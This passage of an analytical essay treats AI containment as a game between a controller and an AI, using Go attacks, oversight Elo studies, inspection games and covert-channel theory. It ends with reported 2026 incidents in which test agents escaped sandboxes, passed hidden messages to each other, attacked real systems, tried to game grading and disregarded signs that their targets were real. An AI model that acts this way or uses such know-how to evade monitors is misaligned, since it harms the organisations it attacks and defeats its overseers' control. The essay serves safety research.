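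Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, used a similar approach against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. In July 2026, Shin won a match two games to one with a two-stone head start, a handicap at which KataGo had previously dominated professionals, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). According to 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the head start was worth about 17 points, and Shin chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

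A head start therefore seems to protect a weaker player best when that player has time to think and can keep the position simple. These matches don't show how large a head start a controller would need against a powerful AI. Chess and Go players know all the rules and can see the whole board, and a controller may have neither advantage.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues tried to measure the effect of unequal skill on oversight directly. They designed four games in which a language model called the Guard tries to stop another, called Houdini, from getting past it. Every model played both roles against many others, and the researchers used the results to give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard rated G should beat a Houdini rated H with probability

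1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site that rates chatbots by which answers people prefer. In their theory, each line is flat for models too weak to play the game, rises with ability, and becomes flat again once more ability no longer helps.

From the fitted lines, they estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability. The trusted model may do this in stages, by overseeing a slightly stronger model that then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Four equal stages, for example, would cover 100 points each. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. The table gives the estimates with the best number of stages for each game.

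| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among six players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is arguing for the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, with a third model narrating | 9.4% |

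A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so Debate's much higher estimated success rate doesn't show that oversight works much better there. The estimated rates generally fall further as the gap in ability grows.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, that the models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and that failures at different stages may not be independent in practice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current pair would perform. Elo ratings also summarise how a player does against a range of opponents, so they don't measure how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

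### When the stronger player loses

Wang and colleagues trained opponents of this kind against KataGo. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it played far above human level and had learned by playing against itself, which should expose its weaknesses. In training, a new program plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. While planning, it can use KataGo's network to predict replies. It has no access to the network's internal settings, and during games it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

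The researchers' first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search (without looking ahead before each move). After the researchers added a defence against this attack, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

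The attackers played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat them, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals, so the three form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Human experts also learned the ring attack and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. The attackers fit Yudkowsky's case of an AI that is weaker overall but searches where its opponent doesn't look, except that here the opponent was another AI.

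In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. First, they added positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training, as its developer had begun to do. Second, they alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

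| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | Uses a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained without the earlier attackers | 512 | 81% |
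| Vision transformer | Retrained version of the original ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo needs to examine only 64 positions per move to be superhuman, so these versions were not handicapped. The vision transformer was weaker and played at about the level of the best humans.

Training on the known attack did make KataGo almost immune to it, and blocking any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. More search also helped. The attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 positions to 27% at 65,536. But no defence held against every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a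 novice can learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against many more attacks, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning, might eventually work.

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain beyond the value of the game. Every successful attacker shows that a player's exploitability is at least as large as that attacker's gain. A failed search for attackers doesn't show that exploitability is low, because a better search might succeed. Only an argument that covers all opponents, like the one for checkers, can put an upper limit on it.

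Strong average performance therefore does not guarantee strong worst-case performance for either side of a containment problem. A monitor that stops every attack its designers try may still fail against one that an AI develops specifically to defeat it. The controller, in turn, may be able to find and exploit weaknesses in an AI that outperforms it at almost everything.

Which side benefits may depend on who can practise against the other. The Go attackers could play an unchanging copy of their opponent and lose as often as they needed to. A developer can usually practise against its own AI in the same way. The AI can do this against a monitor only if it gets a copy of the monitor or many chances to probe it, which is a reason to deny the AI both. But the developer's practice is useful only if the copy behaves as the AI will in real use, and an AI that recognises tests might behave differently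 during them.

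## Losses that cannot be undone, and defences only as good as their weakest point

The programs that learned to beat KataGo first lost many practice games without lasting harm. A controller can't practise this way if its first serious loss is permanent. It may also have to defend many points when the AI needs to get past only one. Both problems weaken the controller's position, but they make the game harder to analyse only under certain conditions.

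### A choice that is final

Game theorists model permanent outcomes as absorbing states. Renault's *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) defines a state as absorbing if play that reaches it stays there forever, whatever the players do. An AI that copied itself beyond anyone's reach might put the controller in such a state. Not every escape does this. After an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems in 2026, the company could still tighten its controls.

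The inspection game ends for good at the first violation, yet it can be solved with a few lines of algebra. Permanent outcomes are harder to analyse in the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day the opponent picks 0 or 1 and the controller tries to predict the number. Neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The controller scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. But the first time the controller predicts 1, play ends, and the controller gets that day's score on every later day too.

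| | Opponent picks 0 | Opponent picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller predicts 0 | 1 today | 0 today |
| Controller predicts 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

In a containment version, 0 could stand for a day when the AI behaves and 1 for a day when it cheats. Predicting 0 means letting it run, and predicting 1 means making a single, final accusation.

If the controller knows how long the game lasts, it can guarantee an average of 1/2 by predicting 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k days are left, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman explain in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*. In a 100-day game, that probability is 1/101 on the first day and 1/2 on the last. The opponent can hold the controller to 1/2 by tossing a coin every day, so the value of the game is 1/2.

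If the game has no known end and the controller cares about its long-run average score, the value is still 1/2, but no strategy guarantees it. If a strategy ever gave some chance of predicting 1, the opponent could pick 0 on the first day that chance arose and toss a coin every day after. The controller would then score 0 forever in some cases and average at most 1/2 in the rest, so its expected average would be below 1/2. A strategy that guaranteed 1/2 could therefore never predict 1, but then an opponent that always picked 1 would keep the controller's score at 0.

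The controller can get a long-run average as close to 1/2 as it likes, but not if it fixes in advance the probability of predicting 1 on each day. The opponent can then pick 0 until the controller has used up almost all its chance of ever predicting 1, and pick 1 forever after. Nearly every prediction of 1 comes on a day when the opponent picks 0, and the average is close to 0.

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found strategies that work in 1968. In the one Renault presents, the controller keeps a counter that starts at, say, 10. It adds one whenever the opponent picks 0, subtracts one whenever the opponent picks 1, and predicts 1 with probability 1 divided by the square of the counter. That probability starts at 1/100. It falls to 1/400 if the opponent has picked 0 ten more times than 1, and rises to 1 if the opponent has picked 1 nine more times than 0. This strategy guarantees a long-run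 average of at least 0.45, and starting the counter at 100 raises the guarantee to 0.495.

Such a strategy needs memory of past play, but perhaps very little. Hansen and colleagues proved that a controller that knows the day number can come arbitrarily close to the value with one more bit of secret memory, updated partly at random. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that the secrecy is essential, because if the opponent can read the memory, no finite number of memory states guarantees the controller any positive average. A readable memory works only if it keeps growing, as the day number does. Babcock and colleagues wanted logs that the AI could not alter, but in the Big Match an AI would also gain from just reading the controller's notes.

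### When permanence makes analysis harder

The difficulty disappears if any of several features of the Big Match changes. If the game has a known last day, the analyst can work backwards from it. If the future is discounted, the controller can play optimally by predicting 1 with the same probability every day. That probability is 1/101 if each day counts for 99% as much as the one before. Hansen and colleagues also point to two kinds of long-run game in which near-optimal play needs no memory. These are games where play keeps returning to every state, so nothing is permanent, and games where the players take turns and see everything.

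Permanence therefore complicates the strategy when the players choose simultaneously and the controller gives equal weight to every day of an indefinite future. A controller could easily face both conditions, since it may not know what the AI is doing when it decides, and it may want containment to hold for as long as the AI exists. The difficulty also depends on whether the opponent can adapt. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) finds that a machine with only two internal states plays optimally in a slightly modified Big Match when its opponent chooses actions with the same probabilities every day.

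Computing the value may also be harder without a discount, though nobody has proved this. The exact value takes at most polynomial memory with or without one. For approximate values, the best known upper bound on the difficulty is lower with a discount. The discounted problem is in a class inside PPAD, the class that contains the search for Nash equilibria, while the undiscounted problem may need guess-and-check with the help of an NP oracle.

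### Learning without a second chance

All of these results assume that the controller knows the rules. If it doesn't, it has the more basic problem of discovering which actions are dangerous.

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the gap between its total reward and that of some reference strategy. A standard guarantee is that average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A learner can meet it while making 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million. Most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works.

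*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the flaw with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. If it first chooses wrongly, it loses almost all the reward it could have had, however many steps remain. Some earlier guarantees avoid this difficulty by comparing the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current position. A learner in Hell meets that standard perfectly, because every action there leads to the same low reward.

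Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge a learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. This is stricter than requiring a low average risk. A learner that runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 on each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

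The learner can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows it what to do in the current situation. It sees whether a catastrophe happened, but never how likely its actions made one. Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation, meaning that if the learner borrows the mentor's answer from another situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They want to guarantee that the learner's chance of survival approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

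In general, this is impossible. Even if the mentor is always safe, a learner that asks the mentor on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof arranges situations along a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

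Suppose there are a million steps, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The learner asks no questions in at least 96% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but the learner makes roughly 480,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 2%.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that the learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable by the usual standards. One version of this condition is that even an adversary choosing the situations could force only a limited number of wrong predictions about what the mentor would do. To limit how many mistakes the learner makes, the algorithm weights candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to propose an action. To limit how dangerous each mistake is, it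 asks the mentor if there is no sufficiently similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action.

The 2025 paper extends the result to learners that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes. The number of questions now grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. If we ignore constants and smaller factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and more than 500,000 in ten. The algorithm also needs full observation and a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

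A controller could apply the idea to a monitor that approves or blocks an AI's actions and sends unfamiliar ones to a human expert. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But local generalisation assumes that no action resembles an approved one while being far more dangerous, and an adversarial AI would look for such actions. The expert must also recognise a dangerous action when they see it, which people may fail to do when the AI knows things they don't, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example.

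Permanent losses make the game harder to write down correctly. A controller can estimate the payoff of a recoverable mistake by making it a few times, but it has to estimate the payoff of an unrecoverable one from advice, theory or comparison with milder cases.

### Holding every position

Suppose a controller has 1,000 defences, each of which holds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. If the AI tests all of them, the chance that all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each defence would have to fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

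An AI that makes a single attempt at a random defence succeeds only one time in a thousand. Its chances improve if the defences differ and it can tell which is weakest. Suppose 999 of them hold 99.99% of the time and one holds only half the time. The average reliability is slightly better than before, and the chance that all of them hold rises to 45%. But an AI that knows which one is weak succeeds half the time on a single attempt. Security against such an AI depends on the reliability of the weakest defence, which the controller may not know. To be 95% confident that one defence fails less than once in a thousand attempts, the controller needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Doing this for all 1,000 defences takes about three million tests, which must include the attacks the AI would actually use.

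These calculations take the strength of each defence as fixed, but both sides can choose where to put their effort. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a contest in which the defender must hold all n fronts and the attacker needs to win only one. Each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total effort spent there, and its effort is deducted from its payoff whether it wins or loses. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, set out the equilibrium. If overall success is worth B to the defender and A to the attacker, and B is at least n − 1 times A, there is an equilibrium in which the defender holds each front with probability B/(A + B), and all n with probability (B/(A + B))ⁿ.

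The table shows the results for B = 20 and A = 1. In every row, the defender spends 20 times as much as the attacker and holds any given front 95% of the time.

| Fronts | Chance of holding all | Defender's total spending | Defender's payoff after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.9 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 78% | 3.7 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 61% | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 38% | 7.2 | 0.4 |

With more fronts than this, the defender's payoff is zero. Clark and Konrad found that this happens when there are many fronts, even if the defender has an advantage at each one, and that defenders then sometimes make no effort at all. The defender also does worse when the attacker values winning more. If success is worth 2 to the attacker instead of 1, the chance of holding ten fronts falls from 61% to 39%. An adversarial AI that ignored its own costs would be even worse for the defender.

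Chance plays a large part in this version, since the side that commits less to a front can still win it. Kovenock and Roberson also describe a version in which the side that commits more always wins. With ten fronts and the original values of 20 and 1, the attacker stays away half the time. Otherwise it attacks a single front, chosen at random, with a random amount of force. The defender has to cover all ten fronts equally, also with a random amount of force. The defender holds every front 75% of the time and ends up with 10 instead of 6.4. An analyst who doesn't know how effort translates into success would therefore misjudge both the attacker's behaviour and the defender's prospects.

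Needing to hold every front also makes the game harder to analyse, because the analyst can no longer study the fronts one at a time. Kovenock and Roberson show that a conflict splits into separate contests if each side's total benefit and total cost are both sums across the fronts. When a single breach loses everything, holding one front is worth nothing unless all the others hold too, so the analyst must consider the whole pattern of effort across the fronts. With only two levels of effort at each of 1,000 fronts, there are about 10³⁰¹ patterns.

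This difficulty can disappear when all the fronts are alike, because one short formula then covers any number of them within its range, even as the defender's position gets worse. The analysis is harder when the fronts differ, and a correct analysis may be impossible when nobody knows how strong each front is.

### Layers, alarms and single attempts

Extra defences help the controller if the AI has to pass all of them in a row, because only one then needs to hold. Suppose each of the 1,000 defences gets a second layer that is just as reliable and fails independently. The AI then gets past a given pair once in a million attempts, and the chance that all 1,000 pairs hold rises from 37% to 99.9%.

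This depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If one failure in ten comes from a flaw that both layers share, the chance that all the pairs hold drops to about 90%, so a breach is about a hundred times as likely as with independent layers. Shared flaws are a realistic worry for AI monitors, given that the same ring attack beat several different Go programs. An adversarial AI would also search for attacks that defeat both layers at once, so failure rates from ordinary accidents may be a poor guide to how often the layers fail together.

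Alarms help because an AI that fails at one defence may not get to try the next. Suppose the AI tries the 1,000 single-layer defences one after another, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that stops it for good. The AI breaks through before any alarm about 1% of the time, compared with 63% if nobody notices failures. A 1% chance of an alarm per failed attempt still cuts its success rate to about 9%. These figures hold only if the controller acts on the alarm and the AI cannot disable it.

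Detecting a failure also gives the controller some of the experience it otherwise can't get when losses are permanent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may sometimes be able to notice close calls, though their algorithm doesn't use them. The 2025 paper suggests that future work could explore learning from bad but survivable events, as when someone becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

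If the controller permanently shuts down any AI it catches, the AI also faces an absorbing state. It cannot find the weakest defence by trial and error, because a wrong guess ends its chances. This protection is weaker if the AI has learned about the defences in another way, such as from documents or from earlier tests that it passed without raising suspicion, or if many copies of the AI are running. If a thousand copies each make one attempt, with independent chances of success of 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, unless the first alarm stops all of them.

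## Actions nobody listed, and whether a model can be both realistic and solvable

The arithmetic about 1,000 defences assumes that the controller knows where all 1,000 are. If the AI can get out at a point where nobody thought to put a defence, the figures describe the wrong game. This is the third sense of "intractable", in which nobody can write the game down correctly.

### What a missing move does to the answer

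In a zero-sum game between a controller and an AI, giving the AI more moves can lower the payoff the controller can guarantee but never raise it. An analyst who overlooks some of the AI's moves may therefore overestimate that payoff, and one who overlooks some of the controller's moves may underestimate it.

The two-period inspection game had a value of −1/3. If the opponent can also disable the inspection unnoticed, a violation always succeeds and the value falls to −1, whatever probabilities the controller uses. A controller that doesn't know about this extra move still calculates −1/3, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

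When goals only partly conflict, leaving out one of the AI's options can make an analysis too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the access game, the controller could end up with 3, 1 or 1.75, depending on the equilibrium. Suppose the AI can also work under close monitoring. This gives the AI 4 and the controller 3 under broad access, and gives each of them 2 under restricted access. Monitored work is then the AI's best choice whatever the controller does, so the controller gives broad access and gets 3. An analyst who left this option out would have been too pessimistic, because they would have counted 1 and 1.75 as possible outcomes.

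### Rich domains

A rich domain, in Yudkowsky's sense, is too large and irregular for people to search completely, and its known rules give them no easy way to prove that a particular event cannot happen.

Chess as a formal game is not rich in this full sense. Nobody can search all of it, but we can still prove that, however strong the opponent is, a bishop that starts on a dark square will never stand on a light one and a player will never have more than nine queens.

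Chess in a room with people and cameras has no such limits. Yudkowsky lists some ways a player could try to win there: annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, switch pieces when nobody is looking, pay off the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A player might also get whatever the victory was supposed to bring by means unrelated to chess. Physical limits such as the speed of light still apply, but they don't rule out any of these actions.

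By this standard, noughts and crosses played on a real table is richer than Go played as pure logic. Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all anyone knows, because most physical things affect many others. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a small example in 2002. They used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. The search was not intelligent in any ordinary sense, yet it used a part of the laboratory that the designers had not considered relevant to the problem.

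### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this difficulty long before advanced AI. In 1973, Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to make sure that the program cannot pass the data to anyone else, including the program's owner.

Some leaks are easy to foresee. The program might save the data in a file, send it in a message, or hide it in something it has good reason to produce, such as the bill for its services. Other leaks use things nobody intended for communication. If the program repeatedly opens and closes a file, another program can test whether the file is in use and read the results as ones and zeros. If the program alternates between heavy and light computation, another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind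 of route a covert channel. It may be slow and noisy, but suitable coding can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson proposed letting the customer specify everything the program may do on such channels and having the operating system enforce it, slowing the program down if necessary. An easier option is to tolerate some leakage but limit its rate, which protects large secrets far better than small ones. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in just over four minutes, while a one-terabyte file, perhaps the size of a large AI model, would take about 250,000 years.

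Both remedies work only on channels that somebody has identified. Babcock and colleagues' first requirement, that a container must block every unintended channel, has the same weakness. An AI can also affect the world in ways other than leaking data.

### Games in which a player is unaware

Game theorists have tried to represent players who don't know all the moves, a condition they call unawareness. A player who is unaware of a move has no opinion about it at all, whereas one who has considered it and given it a probability of zero can still say what would follow from it.

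The usual model of knowledge cannot express unawareness. It has a single list of possible states of the world, and represents a player's ignorance as the set of states the player cannot tell apart. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that, under a few mild conditions, a player in such a model cannot be unaware of one thing while knowing another.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided this problem in 2006 by using several lists of states, some more detailed than others. An unaware player reasons with a list that lacks certain distinctions. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper later extended the approach to games that unfold over time, where a player can become aware of a move by seeing somebody make it.

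Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, also in 2006, used a collection of games. One game describes what is really possible, and each of the others describes what a player thinks is possible at some point. A rule specifies which game each player believes it is in after each sequence of moves. In their version of equilibrium, each player does as well as it can in the game it believes it is playing. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists.

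The inspection game with the disabling move fits this framework because the controller's game leaves out a move that exists in the real game. The controller inspects first with probability 1/3, which is optimal in its own game. The opponent understands both games, so it disables the inspection and violates, and the result is −1. The framework correctly predicts this result and explains why a competent controller would play in a way that leads to it.

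To use a model of unawareness, an analyst must first write down the real game, including the moves the player doesn't know about. Such models don't help a controller that is doing its own analysis, because a controller that could write down a missing move would already be aware of it.

Halpern and Rêgo allow for a player who suspects that the list of moves is incomplete. The player adds a "virtual move", which stands for an action it cannot describe, and guesses the payoff that would follow. Suppose the controller in the inspection game can refuse to run the AI at all, for a loss of 1/2 in forgone work. Running the AI gives an average loss of 1/3 if the list of moves is complete. If an unlisted move would cause a loss of 1, refusing is better once the chance that the AI has such a move exceeds 25%. If the loss would be 10, the threshold is about 1.7%, and if it would be 1,000, the threshold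 is about 1 in 6,000. The virtual move makes the decision explicit, but the decision now depends on how likely an unlisted move is and how much harm it would do, and neither can be learned by studying the listed moves.

### What a realistic model would have to include

Even if nobody can list every move, an analyst might still hope for a simplified model that captures the ones that matter. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need. Their test case is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask which models could help determine whether this is true, and take no position on the answer.

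An argument about a rocket illustrates the method. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. An accurate prediction might require differential calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented yet. But Alice and Bob can check Bob's objection with a much cruder model, provided that it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the flight time. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose, however precise it is otherwise. Even a model with all three features could give the wrong answer if it ignores the Moon's diameter.

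Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to a common argument for the hypothesis. Its premises are that people cannot specify their values perfectly, and that an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. The argument also assumes that people depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them, and that restrictions on a powerful enough AI will fail because the world contains so many ways around them.

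They illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person outside to act for it, build a second robot to which the order doesn't apply, or rub out the chalk. It could also discover how to influence people by some means its makers didn't know existed.

From this argument, Kovarik and colleagues derive four conditions that an informative model must meet:

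- Human concerns must not be primitives, meaning basic elements that the modeller simply labels. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of saying what harm is.
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything. Most video games fail this condition, because their scenery is inert.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe would meet the other conditions and fail this one.
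- The model must include at least one source of ways round restrictions. It can contain other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly, let the AI copy itself, place every restriction inside the environment where the AI can tamper with it, or include dynamics unknown to the AI's designer.

Whatever the argument, the model must meet two further requirements. First, the modeller must at least have tried to describe the real phenomenon. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms, though it is a fair model of the pastime of chess. Second, if anyone is to prove results about the model, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the AI's possible goals and prove that they are near-optimal.

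The table applies these conditions to four settings, including Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. Kovarik and colleagues judge only some of the cases themselves, and the other entries follow from their definitions.

| Setting | Human concerns not primitive | Almost everything modifiable | Extinction possible | Ways round restrictions | Experts can solve it |
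|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | No | No | An opponent who reacts | No |
| Two-player limit poker | No | No | No | An opponent who reacts | Yes |
| Diplomacy against people | Partly | No | No | Other players who react | No |
| The real world | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of them | No |

Poker is the only one of these models that experts have solved, and it is about as uninformative as chess about controlling a powerful adversarial AI. The real world meets every condition for a good model except that it can't be solved. Even a simulation that ran on Newtonian physics would be far too complicated to solve.

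### Does realism rule out solvability?

Kovarik and colleagues think that each condition makes a model harder to analyse. They suggest that a model meeting all of them might be so complex that rigorous evaluation would be "exceedingly difficult". Experimenting instead could mean building ever more powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Present scientific methods might therefore be unable to determine whether AI poses an extinction risk.

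They offer this as a possibility, but their argument doesn't prove it, because every condition can add some complexity without the total being too much. A tiny invented model can meet all four conditions and still have a solution. One example is a grid of 25 cells, each live or dead, that follows the rules of the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. A two-by-two block of live cells, which persists if nothing disturbs it, represents humanity. An AI can flip one cell per step and scores a point for every live cell. A switch beside the grid stops the AI from flipping cells in or around the block, but the AI can turn the switch off.

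In this model, humanity is a pattern of cells rather than a basic element. The AI can dismantle anything, extinction is possible, and the restriction is part of the environment. The grid and switch have 2²⁶ states, or about 67 million, so an ordinary computer can work backwards to find the AI's best strategy for any moderate number of steps. The result would be worthless as evidence about real extinction, because the model is not a serious attempt at accuracy and an analyst can define its humanity exactly, with four cells, whereas the original argument starts from the claim that nobody can define the real one.

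The conditions therefore don't logically rule out solvability. If there is a conflict, it arises because an accurate model has to be large and irregular. Nobody has shown how large it has to be, and size alone wouldn't show that the conditions cause the difficulty, since chess meets almost none of them and remains unsolved. Giving the AI more power also doesn't always make the analysis harder. In some of Chatterjee and Doyen's games, assuming that the adversary sees everything made the problem much easier.

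The case that realism and solvability conflict is strongest for unknown dynamics. An analyst who has solved a model knows all its dynamics, so only a designer inside the model can be ignorant of them. Kovarik and colleagues accept this arrangement, and have the modeller add effects that are kept secret from the AI's designer. As with games with unawareness, the solved model can show how a surprise would harm the designer, but it can't include effects that the analyst doesn't know about.

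The demand for near-optimal strategies is also stronger than necessary, because a controller only needs a limit on how much damage the AI can do. The proof that checkers is a draw gave a similar limit without working out the best opponent's move in every position. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a model nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments.

They also describe two ways the outlook could be better than they fear. First, the question may divide into independent parts, each simple enough to model. An analyst could study separately whether an AI can copy itself off a machine, whether it can persuade its operators, and whether its goal gives it a reason to do either. This works if the answers can be combined afterwards. But when one breach is enough to lose everything, the parts interact, and an AI might use a small success in one to get further in another.

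The second is that the hypothesis concerns goals pursued to the extreme, and real systems may never be capable of that. In that case, extinction would not follow even if the hypothesis were true. But this is less reassuring about containment, because an AI doesn't need extreme ability to find a move that its controller overlooked.

### Test environments that agents got out of

In 2026, AI agents found moves that nobody had listed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that July in which agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

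A game written down before the tests would have had the wrong players and incentives as well as the wrong actions. Agents working on separate tasks left messages for each other in an internal service meant for something else, as in Lampson's examples. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, which made them a loose team that could communicate during play. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests, and many kept attacking after they had the right answer because they believed the grading also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grading didn't, so the extra attacks earned them nothing.

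Some of the agents got in each other's way, and others read the messages and refused to take part, so they also did not behave like the single-minded opponent that a worst-case analysis assumes. Their behaviour was closer to that of the AI in Babcock and colleagues' Mario example, which breaks out of the game to get more points.

Knowledge was also divided within OpenAI. One team noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages.

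Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models attacked the systems of three real organisations while looking for the answers to their exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out. The controller's list of moves was wrong because the controller was mistaken about its own equipment. OpenAI reported a similar misconfiguration in tests by Irregular, the outside firm also involved in Anthropic's evaluations, in which a model attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target.

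Anthropic found its three cases among 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth that the first search had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. But after a fuller assessment it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. In the most worrying case, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst who relied on the first explanation would have attributed the wrong beliefs to the AI, even with a complete record of its actions.

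Testing before release had missed these problems. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within its permitted scope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

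A complete list of moves would not have prevented every incident of the year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took unauthorised actions online. The institute knew the route was open, so the outcome depended on how the model would use it.

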